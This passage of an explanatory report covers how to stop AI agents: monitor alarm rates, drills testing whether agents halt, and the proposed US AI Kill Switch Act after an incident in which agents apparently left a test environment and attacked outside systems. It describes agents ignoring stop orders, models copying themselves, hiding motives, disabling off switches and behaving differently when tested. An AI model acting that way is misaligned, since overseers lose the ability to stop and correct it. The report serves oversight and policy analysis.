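Requiring two warnings before an automatic stop would reduce false alarms. If the warnings were independent and each wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless tasks, both would flag the same harmless task only 0.0001 per cent of the time, or about once in 100 days for this laboratory. That estimate does not apply to two checks that read the same misleading log, because they are not independent. A second check also adds delay and makes the monitor more likely to miss a real problem.

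### Testing whether a stop works

An article in Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent can no longer reach any systems and is no longer doing anything. The drill should involve several agents working together, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group. The article advises against giving agents access to any systems until they have passed the drill.

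The drill should also cover an agent ignoring the order. The company could give its coding agent and the second agent a harmless shared task, such as updating a test database every few seconds, and schedule a later job through an outside service. Staff would order both agents to stop, then use the hypervisor and the other controls if either continued. They would check from outside that the updates had ended, the credentials no longer worked and no replacement machine had started, and should keep checking until after the scheduled job was due.

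A useful drill measures all three delays. The organiser notes when the harmless violation starts, when staff receive an alert, when someone orders the stop and when the last action takes place. If staff know the time beforehand, the drill tests the machinery, but the company learns little about detection. Some drills should therefore be unannounced and take place at night. The company could also give staff an ambiguous alert like the one OpenAI received on 27 June and see whether they pause the test.

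Passing a few drills doesn't show that a stop is very reliable. A stop that fails 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 20 drills in a row. The company would need about 300 drills without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 per cent. Automated tests on disposable machines make that many drills practical for the technical steps, but not for staff decisions. Drills are also weak evidence about an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

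### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would legally require a shutdown capability in the United States. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

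These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend individual accounts and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system or moving its users to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that at least one of these had occurred outside structured testing:

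- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down the system;
- unintended behaviour that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not have its own button or direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

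A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

The bill would do little to shorten the first hours of an incident. A company would have up to 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it, enough time for nearly 59,000 actions at the July rate. An emergency order could also come only after an incident. Such an order would be most useful against a company that knew about a problem and refused to stop. The duty to build a shutdown capability beforehand could help sooner, but only if the company used that capability.

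The duties also fall mainly on companies that provide models. They would not cover the web shop's owner. The email script in `agent-vm` could keep running after the provider had shut down the model. A provider that had published a model's weights could not shut down copies on other people's computers.

It is unclear whether the bill would have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the bill's testing exception ended when the agents left the controlled environment, or that everything they did was still part of the test. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also on sale to customers, which would strengthen the case that the bill covers it. Congress could settle the question by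 limiting the exception to actions that stay inside the test environment.

### Arguments over a legal duty to stop

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act say that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, so companies need a dependable way to stop it and the government needs clear authority to act in an emergency. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls the shutdown requirement a "commonsense safeguard" in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill would also let regulators inspect a precaution that is now voluntary, which matters if competition tempts companies to neglect it.

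Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also warns, in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that companies might treat the legal minimum as enough and stop competing on safety. The delays in the July incident support his first objection. They also support the bill's requirement that companies build their own controls, because OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down every version of the models.

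The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the concern that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The bill's list of incidents, proportionality rule and court review limit the secretary's discretion. But "loss of control" is a broad category, and a company would have to obey an order while challenging it.

Another objection is that a capable model may resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. A hypervisor answers part of this objection because it can stop the virtual machine without the model's cooperation. But it can't stop a copy on someone else's server, and it can't help if the model hides its behaviour so well that nobody orders a stop.

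By 5 October, ten more representatives from both parties had joined Lieu and Moran in sponsoring the bill, according to PolicyRisk. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest leadership post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its session ended on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, supporters would have to reintroduce it.

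A separate Senate bill also stalled. On 16 September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that one senator can block. The bill would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the AI companies. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that an open-ended rule could affect search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay.

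The European Union has already adopted a narrower duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves them in a safe state. The EU has postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules. A coding agent that repairs a web shop would probably not count as high-risk.
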